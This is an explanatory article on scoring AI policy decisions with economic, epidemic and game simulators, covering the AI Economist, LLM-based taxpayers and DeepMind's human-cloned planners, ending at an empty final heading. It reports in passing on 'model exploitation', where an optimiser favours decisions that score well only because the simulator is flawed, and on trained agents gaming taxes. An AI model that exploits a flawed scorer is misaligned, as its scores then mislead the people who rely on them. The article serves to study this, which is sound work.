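# Judging AI decisions by their simulated effects on economies, climate and society

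## How a simulator can stand in for a human judge

Most ways of training and evaluating an AI system rely on a judge who reads the system's answers. A person, or a second AI system that imitates people's verdicts, picks the better of two answers, and training then makes answers like it more likely. This works well enough when the judge can tell how good an answer is by reading it, but less well when the system proposes a tax schedule or a rule about who gets which medicine, because the judge can't see from the text how the proposal will affect millions of people over the following years.

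Another way to judge an AI system's decision is to run it through a simulator, a program that takes a decision and a starting state and predicts what will happen next. Economists, epidemiologists and climate scientists have long used simulators to compare policies that nobody could try out first. Using the simulated outcome to judge an AI system is a newer idea.

Using a simulator in place of a human judge is appealing because of a problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise very capable AI, describes as a dependency trap. People most want help from AI where expert human judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need that same judgement to check that the help is still reliable.

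### What the text of a decision leaves out

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, describe the usual training signal as reactive because someone sees a sampled answer and responds at once, largely on intuition. They illustrate what such a response can miss with Medicare Part D, the prescription-drug benefit that the United States added in January 2006 to its public health insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare had previously paid only for drugs that patients received in a doctor's office or an institution. On average, the benefit did what Congress wanted. Carvalho, Petrie and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare part D on income-related inequality in pharmaceutical expenditure*, found that yearly out-of-pocket drug spending per person over 65 fell from $1,092 in 2003–05 to $686 in 2006–08.

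Sun and colleagues, citing Carvalho and colleagues, write that the programme also unexpectedly created barriers to access for people on low incomes. The cited study measured who received the money, so it does not quite show this. Public drug spending on the poorest two tenths of over-65s rose by 50–70%, while for some richer tenths it more than doubled. This shift had largely faded a few years later.

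More direct evidence comes from *Medication Access and Continuity* (2007), a survey of psychiatrists about 1,183 patients who had both Medicare and Medicaid, the state-run insurance for people on low incomes. About six million people had both, and when Part D began they lost their Medicaid drug coverage and were randomly assigned to private drug plans. In the first four months, 53.4% of the surveyed patients had at least one problem getting their medication and 22.3% stopped a drug at least temporarily, while access improved for 9.7%. The survey had no comparison group and no figures from before the change, and psychiatrists who had seen trouble may have been more likely to reply. Basu, Yin and Alexander used national pharmacy claims and found no evidence that Part D reduced drug use or raised out-of-pocket costs for this population in its first 18 months. Both results could be right, since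 people with serious psychiatric disorders made up only about a third of the six million. Still, years of data have not settled how the programme affected the people most at risk.

Federal guidance told the drug plans that patients who were stable on a medication should not have to seek prior authorization or try a cheaper drug first. A careful reader would have approved of that guidance. Yet in the survey 18.3% of patients were stable on a drug and had to switch anyway, because their plan would not cover or approve a refill. The problem arose from how the private plans acted under pressure to contain costs, and a simulator could have revealed it only if it had modelled the plans' behaviour.

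### The scoring loop

The scored system is the AI whose decisions are being judged. It produces a decision, such as a set of tax rates. The simulator starts from a description of the economy, applies the tax rates and simulates the following years to produce a history of incomes, prices, debts and so on. A formula, the outcome measure, turns this history into one number, which is the decision's score. The developers can use the score for selection, by generating many decisions and keeping the best, or for training, by adjusting the scored system so that high-scoring decisions become more likely.

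In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) built the selection version, in which language-model agents tested candidate tax policies in a simulator of the US economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the language models chose directly, and 10.29% higher in a scenario with an epidemic shock. A search for policies that score well in a simulator usually finds some, so the result shows that the loop runs, but not what the same taxes would do to an actual economy.

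In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) present a design for using a simulator to train a language model. They observe that developers normally judge a model on its response and leave the economic consequences out of training. In their design, a simulated economic loss replaces the learned model of human preferences that would otherwise supply the training signal. The tables for the main training results are still blank, so the paper is evidence about how to build such a system, but not yet about whether it produces better decisions.

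### States, actions and the future

The loop borrows its vocabulary from the mathematics of sequential decisions, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) sets out compactly. A state is a description of the world at one moment. An action is what the decision-maker does in that state. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action, and the reward is a number for how good that step was. A decision rule maps situations to actions. (Machine-learning papers call it a policy, an awkward word in a subject full of tax policies.)

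Let the decision rule π run, and it generates a history with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The standard measure of its worth is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The sum adds up the rewards of one history. The expectation 𝔼 averages over all possible histories, since the transition rule may involve chance. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9 per year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 35% of the same benefit today, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. In a decision about the climate, the choice of γ alone can determine which option scores higher.

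A simulation covers a limited number of steps, and the number that count is called the horizon. Dubey and colleagues found that the horizon mattered when they tested their simulators with hand-picked actions. In a simulated recession, an interest-rate cut produced an economic loss of 248, compared with 216 for doing nothing. But the objective covered only a short period, and they caution that the result does not show the cut to be a mistake over a longer one.

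The expectation in the formula should average the return over histories that follow the world's own transition rule, but nobody can write that rule down. A simulator supplies a substitute rule, and the score is the expected return under it.

Simulating an economy well enough to replace a human judge is hard, and *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why by contrasting economies with physics. Planets move the same way whatever anyone believes about them, but households and banks act on their expectations and so change the conditions they were trying to predict. Han and colleagues therefore include in the economy's state not only prices and employment but also what each participant owns and believes and the institutional rules in force. Official statistics record only part of this information.

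### Four sources of rules

Simulators differ mainly in where their transition rules come from. In the oldest kind, a modeller writes the rules as equations. The six macroeconomic models that Dubey and colleagues use are of this kind. Several are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks arrive and prices adjust until markets clear. An economist can read the equations and object to one of them, but the modeller has to think of every relevant response beforehand. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same problem in classical agent-based models, which simulate a population person by person, with each person following rules that the modeller wrote.

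Trained agents loosen that constraint. The modeller gives each simulated household a goal, such as balancing consumption against hours worked, and the household learns by trial and error how to do well under the current tax rules. When the rules change, the households learn again, so they can respond by working less, for example, even if nobody programmed that response. The scored system is called a planner if it sets the rules for these households. Real households may not pursue the same goal or learn in the same way.

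A third option is to fit the rules to records of what people did. Mi and colleagues trained neural networks on the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2014–2018 to predict how households adjust their spending and working hours, and tested them on 2020–2024. The predicted and observed distributions of spending overlapped by 94.9%, but this somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because each prediction starts from what the household was already spending. The errors in predicting the changes themselves were 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours, on a scale where always guessing the average change would give an error of 1. These errors are the greater concern because a tax takes effect through changes in behaviour.

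Last, the simulator can be a language model that predicts events in words, drawing on the news and history in its training text. Sun and colleagues use one to project what might follow if people acted on a piece of advice. A language model can cover almost any subject, but according to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, most simulators of this kind lack calibration, meaning that nobody has adjusted them until their output matches observed data. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), where language models forecast events in a strategy game to advise a player, the advice raised scores on average. One adviser corrected the player's misreading of a risk and saved two cities. Another recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which set back the player's research.

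Fitted models and language models are both learned world models, meaning simulators that get their rules from data through machine learning. Real systems often combine learned and hand-written parts, as when Mi and colleagues join their learned households to hand-written equations for production, banking and government debt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees relative to a model of the world. It ranks ways of building that model by how much safety each would give if it worked, with a trained black box near the bottom and models that human experts have fully audited well above it. It also concedes that for something like the world economy, a model written entirely by hand may never be accurate enough.

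### Scoring a proposal, or letting the system act

In the simplest arrangement, the system being scored submits a proposal, and the simulator plays it out and returns a score. Alternatively, the system can act inside the simulated world, where its earlier choices affect the conditions it faces later. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) takes this second approach. Each week, a language-model agent receives recent case numbers and its own stored memories and sets a level of restrictions on businesses. A standard epidemic model then advances the infection under those restrictions, and in one version the simulated public also changes its behaviour in response. Such a run tests the agent's decision rule, including how it reacts when things go badly, rather than a single plan.

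The decision must reach the simulator in a form that it can process. Dubey and colleagues let their model name one policy lever and a magnitude within fixed bounds. The model may add a short rationale, but this has no effect on the simulated economy and earns no direct reward. A human judge would find it hard to ignore a persuasive rationale. The restriction also excludes anything a lever cannot express, and a good deal of real policy consists of wording, such as the guidance to the Part D drug plans.

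The simulator replaces the judge's guess about consequences, but people still decide what to model and what to count. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* separates the world model, which describes what would happen, from the specification, which describes what is acceptable and which society should ideally settle by collective deliberation. Part D shows how much the result can depend on the specification. Given the same history, the programme would have scored well on a measure based on average out-of-pocket spending and worse on one based on the poor's share of public drug money.

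Sun and colleagues see an advantage in this division because a simulator that only predicts events need not share human values. Their own system does not fully separate prediction from value judgments, because the language model also rates how severe each event would be, and severity depends partly on values.

### When the simulator leaves something out

Suppose a city wants to charge drivers for entering its centre, and an AI system has proposed two charges, 5 and 10 (all figures here are invented). The simulator models how a higher charge keeps more cars out of the centre. It doesn't include side streets, so it doesn't account for the drivers who go round the charging zone and clog the roads beside it.

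| Charge | Hours of delay saved, in the simulator | Hours of delay saved, in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 150 | 40 |

The score favours the charge of 10, which is the worse one, because the simulator's overestimate of the savings grows with the charge, from 40 hours to 110. If diversion had reduced the savings by 40 hours under both charges, the true savings would have been 60 and 110 hours, and the score would have favoured the better charge despite the overestimate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the term "model exploitation" for this kind of reversal, in which two decision rules rank in opposite orders in the simulator and in the world.

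Measuring what is already in the simulator more accurately does not help. Suppose the city tries the charge of 5, observes 60 hours saved instead of the predicted 100, and scales down the simulated drivers' response to match. The simulator now correctly predicts 60 hours for the charge of 5, but it predicts 90 for the charge of 10. It still recommends the wrong charge, even though its record of predictions has improved. This is a misspecification, a structural difference between the simulator and the world that no choice of parameter values can remove. The remedy is to add the side streets.

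In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a change of policy alters people's expectations and choices, so equations estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. The talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation* applies similar reasoning to AI assistants. If one person's assistant books tables at a dozen restaurants and cancels all but one, it does little damage. Once everybody's assistant does it, restaurants charge cancellation fees or stop taking bookings by phone. Inspecting a single booking would not reveal this effect, and neither would a simulator in which restaurants never change their rules.

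A good fit to past data is little assurance that a simulator will judge a decision correctly, because a response it leaves out may not have mattered until the decision provoked it. The simulator of Mi and colleagues, started from 2014 data and left to run, closely tracked the general path of US output but missed the contraction of 2020. It reproduced the fall in output and the rise in debt relative to GDP when they added the pandemic's effect on working hours. Scoring, however, requires comparing different decisions from the same starting point, and they note that no observed truth exists to check such comparisons against. A city that adopts the charge of 10 will find out that it saved 40 hours and not 150, but won't find out that the charge of 5 would have saved 60.

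## Economic simulators populated by trained agents

The AI Economist, from the research arm of the software company Salesforce, is the best-developed tax simulator that relies on trained agents to find their own responses to a policy. In its fullest version, described in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), simulated workers learn to make a living under an income tax while a planner learns which tax rates to set.

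### An economy of wood, stone and houses

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 with ten. The workers walk around collecting wood and stone, which they can sell to each other. A worker who has one unit of each can build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take labour.

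A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in increments of five percentage points. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what everyone owns and the market activity, but not how skilled anyone is.

Worker *i* at time *t* has the utility

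$$u_{i,t} = \frac{C_{i,t}^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L_{i,t}$$

where *C* is the worker's coins after tax, *L* is all the labour done so far, and η, which is above zero, sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. If η were 0.5, a worker with 100 coins would gain 2 units of utility from another 21 coins, while a worker with 400 coins would need another 41 for the same gain. The worker's reward at each step is the change in utility, so over a whole run the worker is trying to end up with many coins for little labour.

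The planner's reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues define in two ways and optimise in separate experiments:

$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i \omega_i u_i \quad\text{with}\quad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{welfare} = \left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right)\times\sum_i C_i$$

The first formula, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, adds up everyone's utility but gives more weight to the poor. The second multiplies equality by productivity. The Gini index measures inequality, and the bracket equals 1 when all *N* workers hold the same number of coins and 0 when one of them holds everything. The best tax rates here sometimes depended on which formula the planner used.

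### Two learners at once

The workers and the planner are neural networks that train by reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and become more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. Training both together is difficult because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, each side faces a problem that keeps changing as the other side learns. Habits that earned workers high rewards under the old tax rates may stop doing so under the new ones, and the planner is scoring its taxes on workers who have not yet learned how to respond to them. Workers can also easily learn to do nothing early in training, because almost everything they do at that stage takes labour and very little of it earns coins.

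Zheng and colleagues deal with this by training in stages. The first 50 million steps have no taxes, and the workers' penalty for labour rises gradually. The next billion steps include taxes, with a cap on rates that also rises gradually. Early in this second stage, an extra term in the planner's training objective rewards randomness, so the planner sets nearly random rates and the workers learn to respond to many different taxes. The planner begins to optimise only as that term weakens.

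When the researchers let the planner start too early, it failed to improve welfare, partly because poorly trained workers distorted its reward. A score from such a simulator therefore depends on how well the simulated people have learned, as well as on the simulation's rules.

### The Saez benchmark

The natural competitor is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate (the rate on the next coin earned) at income *z*:

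$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

*G* is the weight society gives to extra money for people earning more than *z*, and *a* describes how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises above *z*. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. The best rate is lower when people respond more strongly to taxes. If *G* is 0 and *a* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of about 36%, and an elasticity of 3 gives about 14%.

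Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy where the formula's assumptions hold. A hundred workers each choose their hours once, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. The planner's tax rates and the resulting welfare were almost the same as the formula's. This is good evidence that the two-level training finds the best tax when the best tax is known, but the experiment didn't test whether the simulated workers resemble real ones.

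In Gather-Trade-Build, where workers trade and can plan across years, the planner did better than the Saez tax formula. With four workers on the more open of the two maps, it raised utilitarian welfare by 8% and the product of equality and productivity by 12% relative to the formula. With ten workers on that map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The comparison was fair because Zheng and colleagues gave the formula the elasticity that worked best for it. The usual method, a regression on incomes and tax rates, gave an elasticity of about 0.87 in the four-worker economy, but the formula produced the most welfare with an elasticity of about 3. They attribute much of this gap to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income even though both earned far less than 204 coins.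 The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect other people's incomes.

The planner's own tax schedule was odd, on average setting the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and low rates above and below that range. It also changed with the map, for example depending on which workers started in the half with more resources. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts, but it is also a reason for caution, because nobody knows which map, if any, resembles a real country.

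Later work suggests that the planner was more complex than necessary. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) replaced all the planner's inputs with a constant, and the planner performed just as well. Its gains apparently came from finding good fixed rates, not from reacting to the state of the economy. The paper also compared the AI Economist with a much simpler method, which mostly repeats the best option found so far and occasionally tries another. The simpler method matched or beat the AI Economist in two of three other simulated worlds. Language models that chose policies directly, given the results of earlier choices, needed fewer trials than either method.

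### Tax gaming

The trained workers also learned to reduce their tax in ways nobody had programmed. In an invented example, the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax. Someone who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. High earners in Gather-Trade-Build similarly learned to alternate between years of high and low income, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates.

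This happened under the planner's taxes but not under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income, so bunching income together doesn't help. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected more than the other tax systems did.

Tax gaming is the best argument for trained agents. A modeller who wrote the workers' rules by hand could easily have left it out, and easily gamed taxes would then have looked better in the simulation than they really were. However, the trained workers could only find tricks that the simulator allowed. They could shift income from one year to another, but they could not hide it, because the simulator recorded everything they earned.

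### The 2020 version and its human players

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the first paper on the system, reported a 16% improvement over the Saez tax in the trade-off between equality and productivity. This larger figure often appears beside the 2022 results, but it comes from earlier experiments, in which the researchers estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula from the simulated economy. The 2022 paper instead used the elasticity that performed best, which made the formula harder to beat and may explain part of the drop from 16% to 12%.

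The 2020 paper also reports the only test in which people replaced the simulated workers. The researchers recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute rounds under different tax systems. Each player's pay depended on the utility they achieved and averaged $11.26 for about half an hour. To make the game playable, the researchers removed trading and counted only building as labour. They also cut the tax bracket boundaries to a third of their original values because people earned less than the trained agents had.

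Players faced a single fixed tax schedule, named Camelback for its shape, rather than the adaptive planner behind the 16% figure. In simulation, Camelback had done about as well as the Saez tax. In the first batch, with 58 players, it roughly tied with the Saez and US federal taxes on equality times productivity, and only its lead over having no tax was statistically significant. In the second batch, with 51 players, it beat all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that favoured poorer players.

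The human players blocked each other from the wood and stone and trapped each other in corners, which the trained agents had not learned to do. Even so, the tax systems ranked in much the same order as they had in simulation. This is encouraging, since scoring depends on the ranking. But people and agents were playing nearly the same game, so the test does not show whether the game resembles an economy.

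### The Lucas critique

The Lucas critique is Robert Lucas's warning that equations estimated under an old policy may not hold under a new one. For example, if an economist fits a line to people's working hours while tax rates vary between 20% and 30%, the line cannot show that at 60% some of them would retire early or take their income in a different year. As Mi and colleagues recount, the critique led economists towards models that start from things a policy should not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and then work out how people would behave under each policy.

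The AI Economist uses the same strategy, with reinforcement learning instead of equations. Zheng and colleagues write that it "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt along with the tax. The claim is about half right. The workers do learn new behaviour for each tax, and tax gaming shows that this behaviour can be quite different from what they do under other taxes.

The problem is that parts of the simulation are fixed, including the utility function, which Zheng and colleagues assumed, and the workers' 50 possible actions. Workers cannot learn a new skill, move abroad, save for retirement or stop working to look after a child, so no simulated tax can cause any of these things. To add some realism, the researchers adjusted the workers' skills, the labour each action requires and η until incomes under the US-style tax roughly matched American incomes in 2018. But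 very different mixtures of skill and willingness to work can produce the same incomes under one tax and different incomes under another. Matching one year's incomes therefore does not establish how strongly people respond to a tax change, which is the most important information for setting taxes.

### A pandemic fitted to American data

Much of the same team then built a version that used more data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) simulates the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and each chooses among ten levels of strictness for its restrictions. The planner is the federal government, which can pay each person up to about $55 a day. Every actor maximises a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index,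 based on output.

The simulated governments act on a standard epidemic model, which moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered. The researchers assumed that the infection rate in each state falls in a straight line as restrictions tighten, with a delay of 29 days, and that unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. They fitted these relationships to data up to November 2020 and used December to tune the fit. When they replayed the real restrictions, the simulator accounted for 80% of the variance in unemployment and 39% of the variance in deaths during 2020. On data from the first four months of 2021, not used in the fitting or tuning, it accounted for 54% and 35%, which is respectable for unemployment but weak for deaths.

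The AI governments imposed stricter rules at the start of the pandemic and relaxed them sooner than the real ones did. In the simulation, this led to considerably fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and welfare improved in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The planner paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality.

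The subsidy is tiny largely because of the simulator's accounting. Each dollar paid out adds one dollar to a state's output and takes at least one dollar, the cost of borrowing it, off the federal total. A payment can therefore never improve the federal economic index directly, and it helps the planner only by persuading states to accept stricter rules. The simulator also treats everyone within a state alike, so it doesn't represent families who can't pay the rent, and the planner has no reason to help them. When the researchers gave health four times as much weight relative to the economy in the federal government's objective, the planner paid out $4.4 trillion instead.

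Trott and colleagues also tested what would happen if their calibration was wrong. Without retraining the AI governments, they changed how strongly infections respond to restrictions by up to 15% in either direction, and how strongly unemployment responds by up to 50%. The AI policies still outperformed the real ones in most combinations, but not when both changes were large.

This check is useful, but it favors the AI policies, which could adjust to the altered infection and unemployment figures while the real policies were replayed unchanged. Actual governors would have adjusted too. The check also changes only the strength of responses that the simulator already includes. The simulator leaves out infections that cross state lines. It also leaves out public fatigue with restrictions, so a given level of strictness works as well the second time as the first. Trott and colleagues acknowledge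 both simplifications, and that they trained the policies with data that nobody had in March 2020.

The pandemic version is more exposed to the Lucas critique than the tax version. Its governments adapt, but its public is a set of equations fitted to how people behaved under the policies of 2020. Using data made the simulation more realistic but sacrificed some of the adaptation that the method was meant to capture.

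### Language models as taxpayers

Two systems from 2025 replace trained agents with language models that play particular people. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated a hundred workers with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker chooses how many hours to work and has a short biography based on US census statistics. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy of the model sets the tax rates, using the results of earlier rates.

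The biographies have limited influence, because workers still maximise a formula much like the AI Economist's. In one version, the prompt includes guidance, for instance that working less has lowered their utility and they should work more. Human-like judgement enters mainly through a penalty in another version, where a worker also loses utility if the language model, speaking as that person, is dissatisfied with the taxes.

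Saez's method did better than the planner in Karten and colleagues' results, although they write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's solution. With the seven US tax brackets, a Saez-style search raised welfare by 114% over current US rates, while the planner's rates raised it by 93%. Saez's method also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. Each Saez calculation started from the planner's rates, so the planner contributed to both results.

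Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote on who sets the taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. Voting lets the institutions change along with the economy, and the researchers argue that this softens the Lucas critique. Their argument still relies on the simulated voters responding to taxes as real voters would.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to simulate 50 households, each with a name, age, city and job. Every month, each household decides how willing it is to work and how much of its money to spend, and every quarter it reviews its past decisions. Another language model adjusts the tax rates. Over 120 simulated months, its rates produced a better combination of equality and productivity than the Saez tax, US federal tax or no tax.

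The AI Economist and TaxAgent gave opposite results for an economy without taxes. In the AI Economist, it was always the most productive, because taxes discouraged work. In TaxAgent, it was the least productive, with unemployment above 10%, compared with 2–5% under the taxes. Part of the difference may arise because TaxAgent measures productivity by household wealth, which depends on saving as well as production. But the gap in unemployment suggests that its simulated households also behaved differently from those in the AI Economist.

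Wang and colleagues regard the untaxed economy's poor performance as realistic and as an advantage over traditional models. They do not establish its cause, and it could reflect how this particular language model writes about work and money. Their robustness check doesn't rule this out, because they swapped only the language model that sets the taxes. The results were similar, but the check did not change the households, whose behavior determines whether a tax works.

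### The 2026 successors and actual policy

In 2026, Mi and colleagues fitted simulated households to survey data. The households copy recorded behaviour (behavioural cloning), so nobody has to invent a utility function for them. The simulator's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual US output, consumption and productive capital. But 2024 had no abrupt economic turn, and the households learned their habits under the taxes of 2014–2018. If a planner proposes a very different policy, the Lucas critique applies to these households in its original form.

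Dubey and colleagues instead chose the equation-based models that economists developed partly in response to Lucas, and they plan to test whether a decision rule learned in one model still works in another. They expect training on several models to make the rule more robust, but write that this training "cannot remove model misspecification".

These designs differ in where they get people's responses. Trained agents can respond to a tax that has never existed, but their preferences are assumed. Cloned households copy the habits of real people, but only of people living under taxes that have existed. Language-model personas seem to combine realistic habits with the ability to respond to a new tax, but the two systems built with them give little evidence that those responses are accurate. Cloned households are probably the safest choice for simulating a small change to a familiar tax, but there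 is little reason to trust any available design for a radical change.

None of these systems' developers report that a government has adopted a policy designed by one of the planners. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the AI Economist, wrote in 2022 that their results were not ready for real-world policy, and Trott and colleagues declined to endorse the use of their pandemic policies. Salesforce released the code for both simulators, and its documented use since then has been in research. For example, Gasztowtt and colleagues tested which parts of the planner were needed.

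## Simulated people learned from human data

Mi and colleagues could clone households' behavior only under existing taxes, but researchers who use a laboratory game can try hundreds of rules on real people, learn how people respond, and then test the simulator's predictions for a rule nobody had tried. A group at Google DeepMind has done this with two games, and its experiments are probably the best evidence so far that a decision that scores well with simulated people can also score well with real ones.

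The researchers record people playing a game under various rules and train neural networks, called behavioural clones, to imitate the players. They then use reinforcement learning to train a planner that sets the rules for the clones, because training it on people would take too long and cost too much. Finally, they test the planner on new people and add those recordings to the training data for the next set of clones.

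### A redistribution rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used this loop on an investment game. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a planner decides how to share it out. After playing under two different rules, the players vote on which one to play under again. The planner was trained to win those votes.

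The learned rule beat three standard ones. It won 66.2% of the votes against equal sharing and 60.8% against giving each player back 1.6 times their own contribution. The strongest of the three paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. Against that rule, the learned rule won 54.5% of the votes overall but only 47.4% when the starting coins were most unequal, which is statistically a tie. The two rules worked in much the same way, except that the learned rule paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

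To test whether the human data mattered, the researchers also trained a second planner on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings, much like the workers in the AI Economist. When people tried both planners' rules, 57.2% preferred those of the planner trained on clones of human players. The second planner had learned to pay the three poorer players, who are a majority of the voters, and to neglect the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. The two planners' rules did equally well when all four players started with the same number of coins, so self-interested agents were a good enough model of people only in the equal game.

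### The common-pool game

In the investment game, each round starts afresh with new coins. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, moved to a game in which today's decisions determine what is left for tomorrow. Four players depend on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In round *t*, the planner gives player *i* an amount *e* from the pool. The player returns some part of it, *c*, and keeps the rest. Whatever the players return grows by 40% on the way back, so the pool changes as follows:

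$$R_{t+1} = \min\left(200,\; R_t - \sum_i e_{i,t} + (1+r)\sum_i c_{i,t}\right), \qquad r = 0.4$$

If the pool falls to zero, it can't recover. The planner's score is the surplus, the total that all four players keep over the whole game.

Suppose the planner hands out the entire pool of 200 units, 50 to each of four players. If everyone returns 36, the pool gets back 4 × 36 × 1.4 = 201.6 units and is full again, and each player is 14 units richer. If one player keeps all 50, the pool refills only to 151.2. Any player can gain immediately by keeping more, but if the planner keeps handing out the whole pool, it lasts only if players keep no more than about 29% of what they receive.

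Koster and colleagues compared the planner with three hand-written rules, all given by one formula:

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

With *w* = 1, every player gets an equal share, including those who return nothing. With *w* = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned in the last round. A player who returns nothing in one round therefore gets nothing in the next, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded. The mixed rule sets *w* to 0.5.

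The clones learned from 537 recorded games, which covered random rules, a wide range of values of *w* and some early prototypes of the planner. Each clone received the information a player saw on screen: what all four players were offered, what each had returned in the previous round, and the size of the pool. It also had a memory, so it could react to earlier rounds. It predicted the probability of each amount the player might return from the offer. The researchers kept four versions of the network, picking ones whose simulated games went well under the hand-written rules and badly under a random one.

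### The first test on new players

In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each of the four systems. Each game lasted 40 rounds, though players did not know this in advance.

| System | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Players still active at the end | Inequality of surplus (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | all four | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | all four | about 0.1 |
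| Proportional | 60% | never all four | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | all four in more than half of them | just over 0.2 |

The planner produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, the best of the three baselines, with much less inequality. The equal and mixed rules look fairer in the table mostly because their pools tended to collapse, leaving everyone with little.

When the pool was low, the planner favoured players who tended to replenish it, and it cut off those who returned nothing. Unlike the proportional rule, it usually brought them back after one to five rounds, with a generous offer that gave them something to return. As the pool filled, the planner shared more equally.

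The simulator should be judged mainly by how well the clones' games predicted the human ones. Koster and colleagues compared the two on total surplus, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. Under all four systems, the human results largely matched the clones' results. The agreement is impressive, but the researchers already knew from exploratory games with people how well the planner worked. Simulations with the clones also predicted that games with no round limit would last an average of 271 rounds under the planner, compared with 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one. Human games ended at round 40, so most of that prediction remains untested.

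### A rule simple enough to explain

The planner was a neural network, and nobody could have told the players exactly how it would treat them. Koster and colleagues therefore tried to capture what it did in a formula. They kept the equation for the hand-written rules but let *w* depend on the size of the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{k}$$

They tried many values of *k* on the clones, and 22 gave the highest surplus. With *k* at 22, *w* is about 0.002 when the pool holds 150 units and only 0.32 at 190, so the rule rewards contributors until the pool is nearly full and then lets everyone back in. In the simulations, rules that let people back earlier did worse because the returning players received too little to take a real part in the game.

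In the second experiment, 40 groups played under the planner, 40 under this simple rule and 40 under the proportional rule, and players now read a description of their system. The planner and the simple rule both produced more surplus than the proportional rule, with no detectable difference between the two, and the simple rule produced the least inequality. Simulations with the clones had predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the planner, even though the clones' training data contained no games played under that rule. This experiment is a better test of the simulator than the first because the researchers had designed the simple rule using only the clones.

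They then retrained everything on 990 games, including the human data from both experiments. In the third experiment, with 80 groups per system, the new planner earned a higher surplus than the simple rule but again produced more inequality, roughly as the new clones had predicted. Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The instructions may account for part of this preference, because they explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's goal, which was to make everyone as much money as possible.

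A final experiment tested whether people would learn to get around the planner. Forty groups played three games in a row under the new planner, and another 40 did so under the proportional rule. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. This suggests that the planner, which had learned from the clones, remained effective as players gained experience, at least over three games.

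### Why the clones worked, and why an economy is harder

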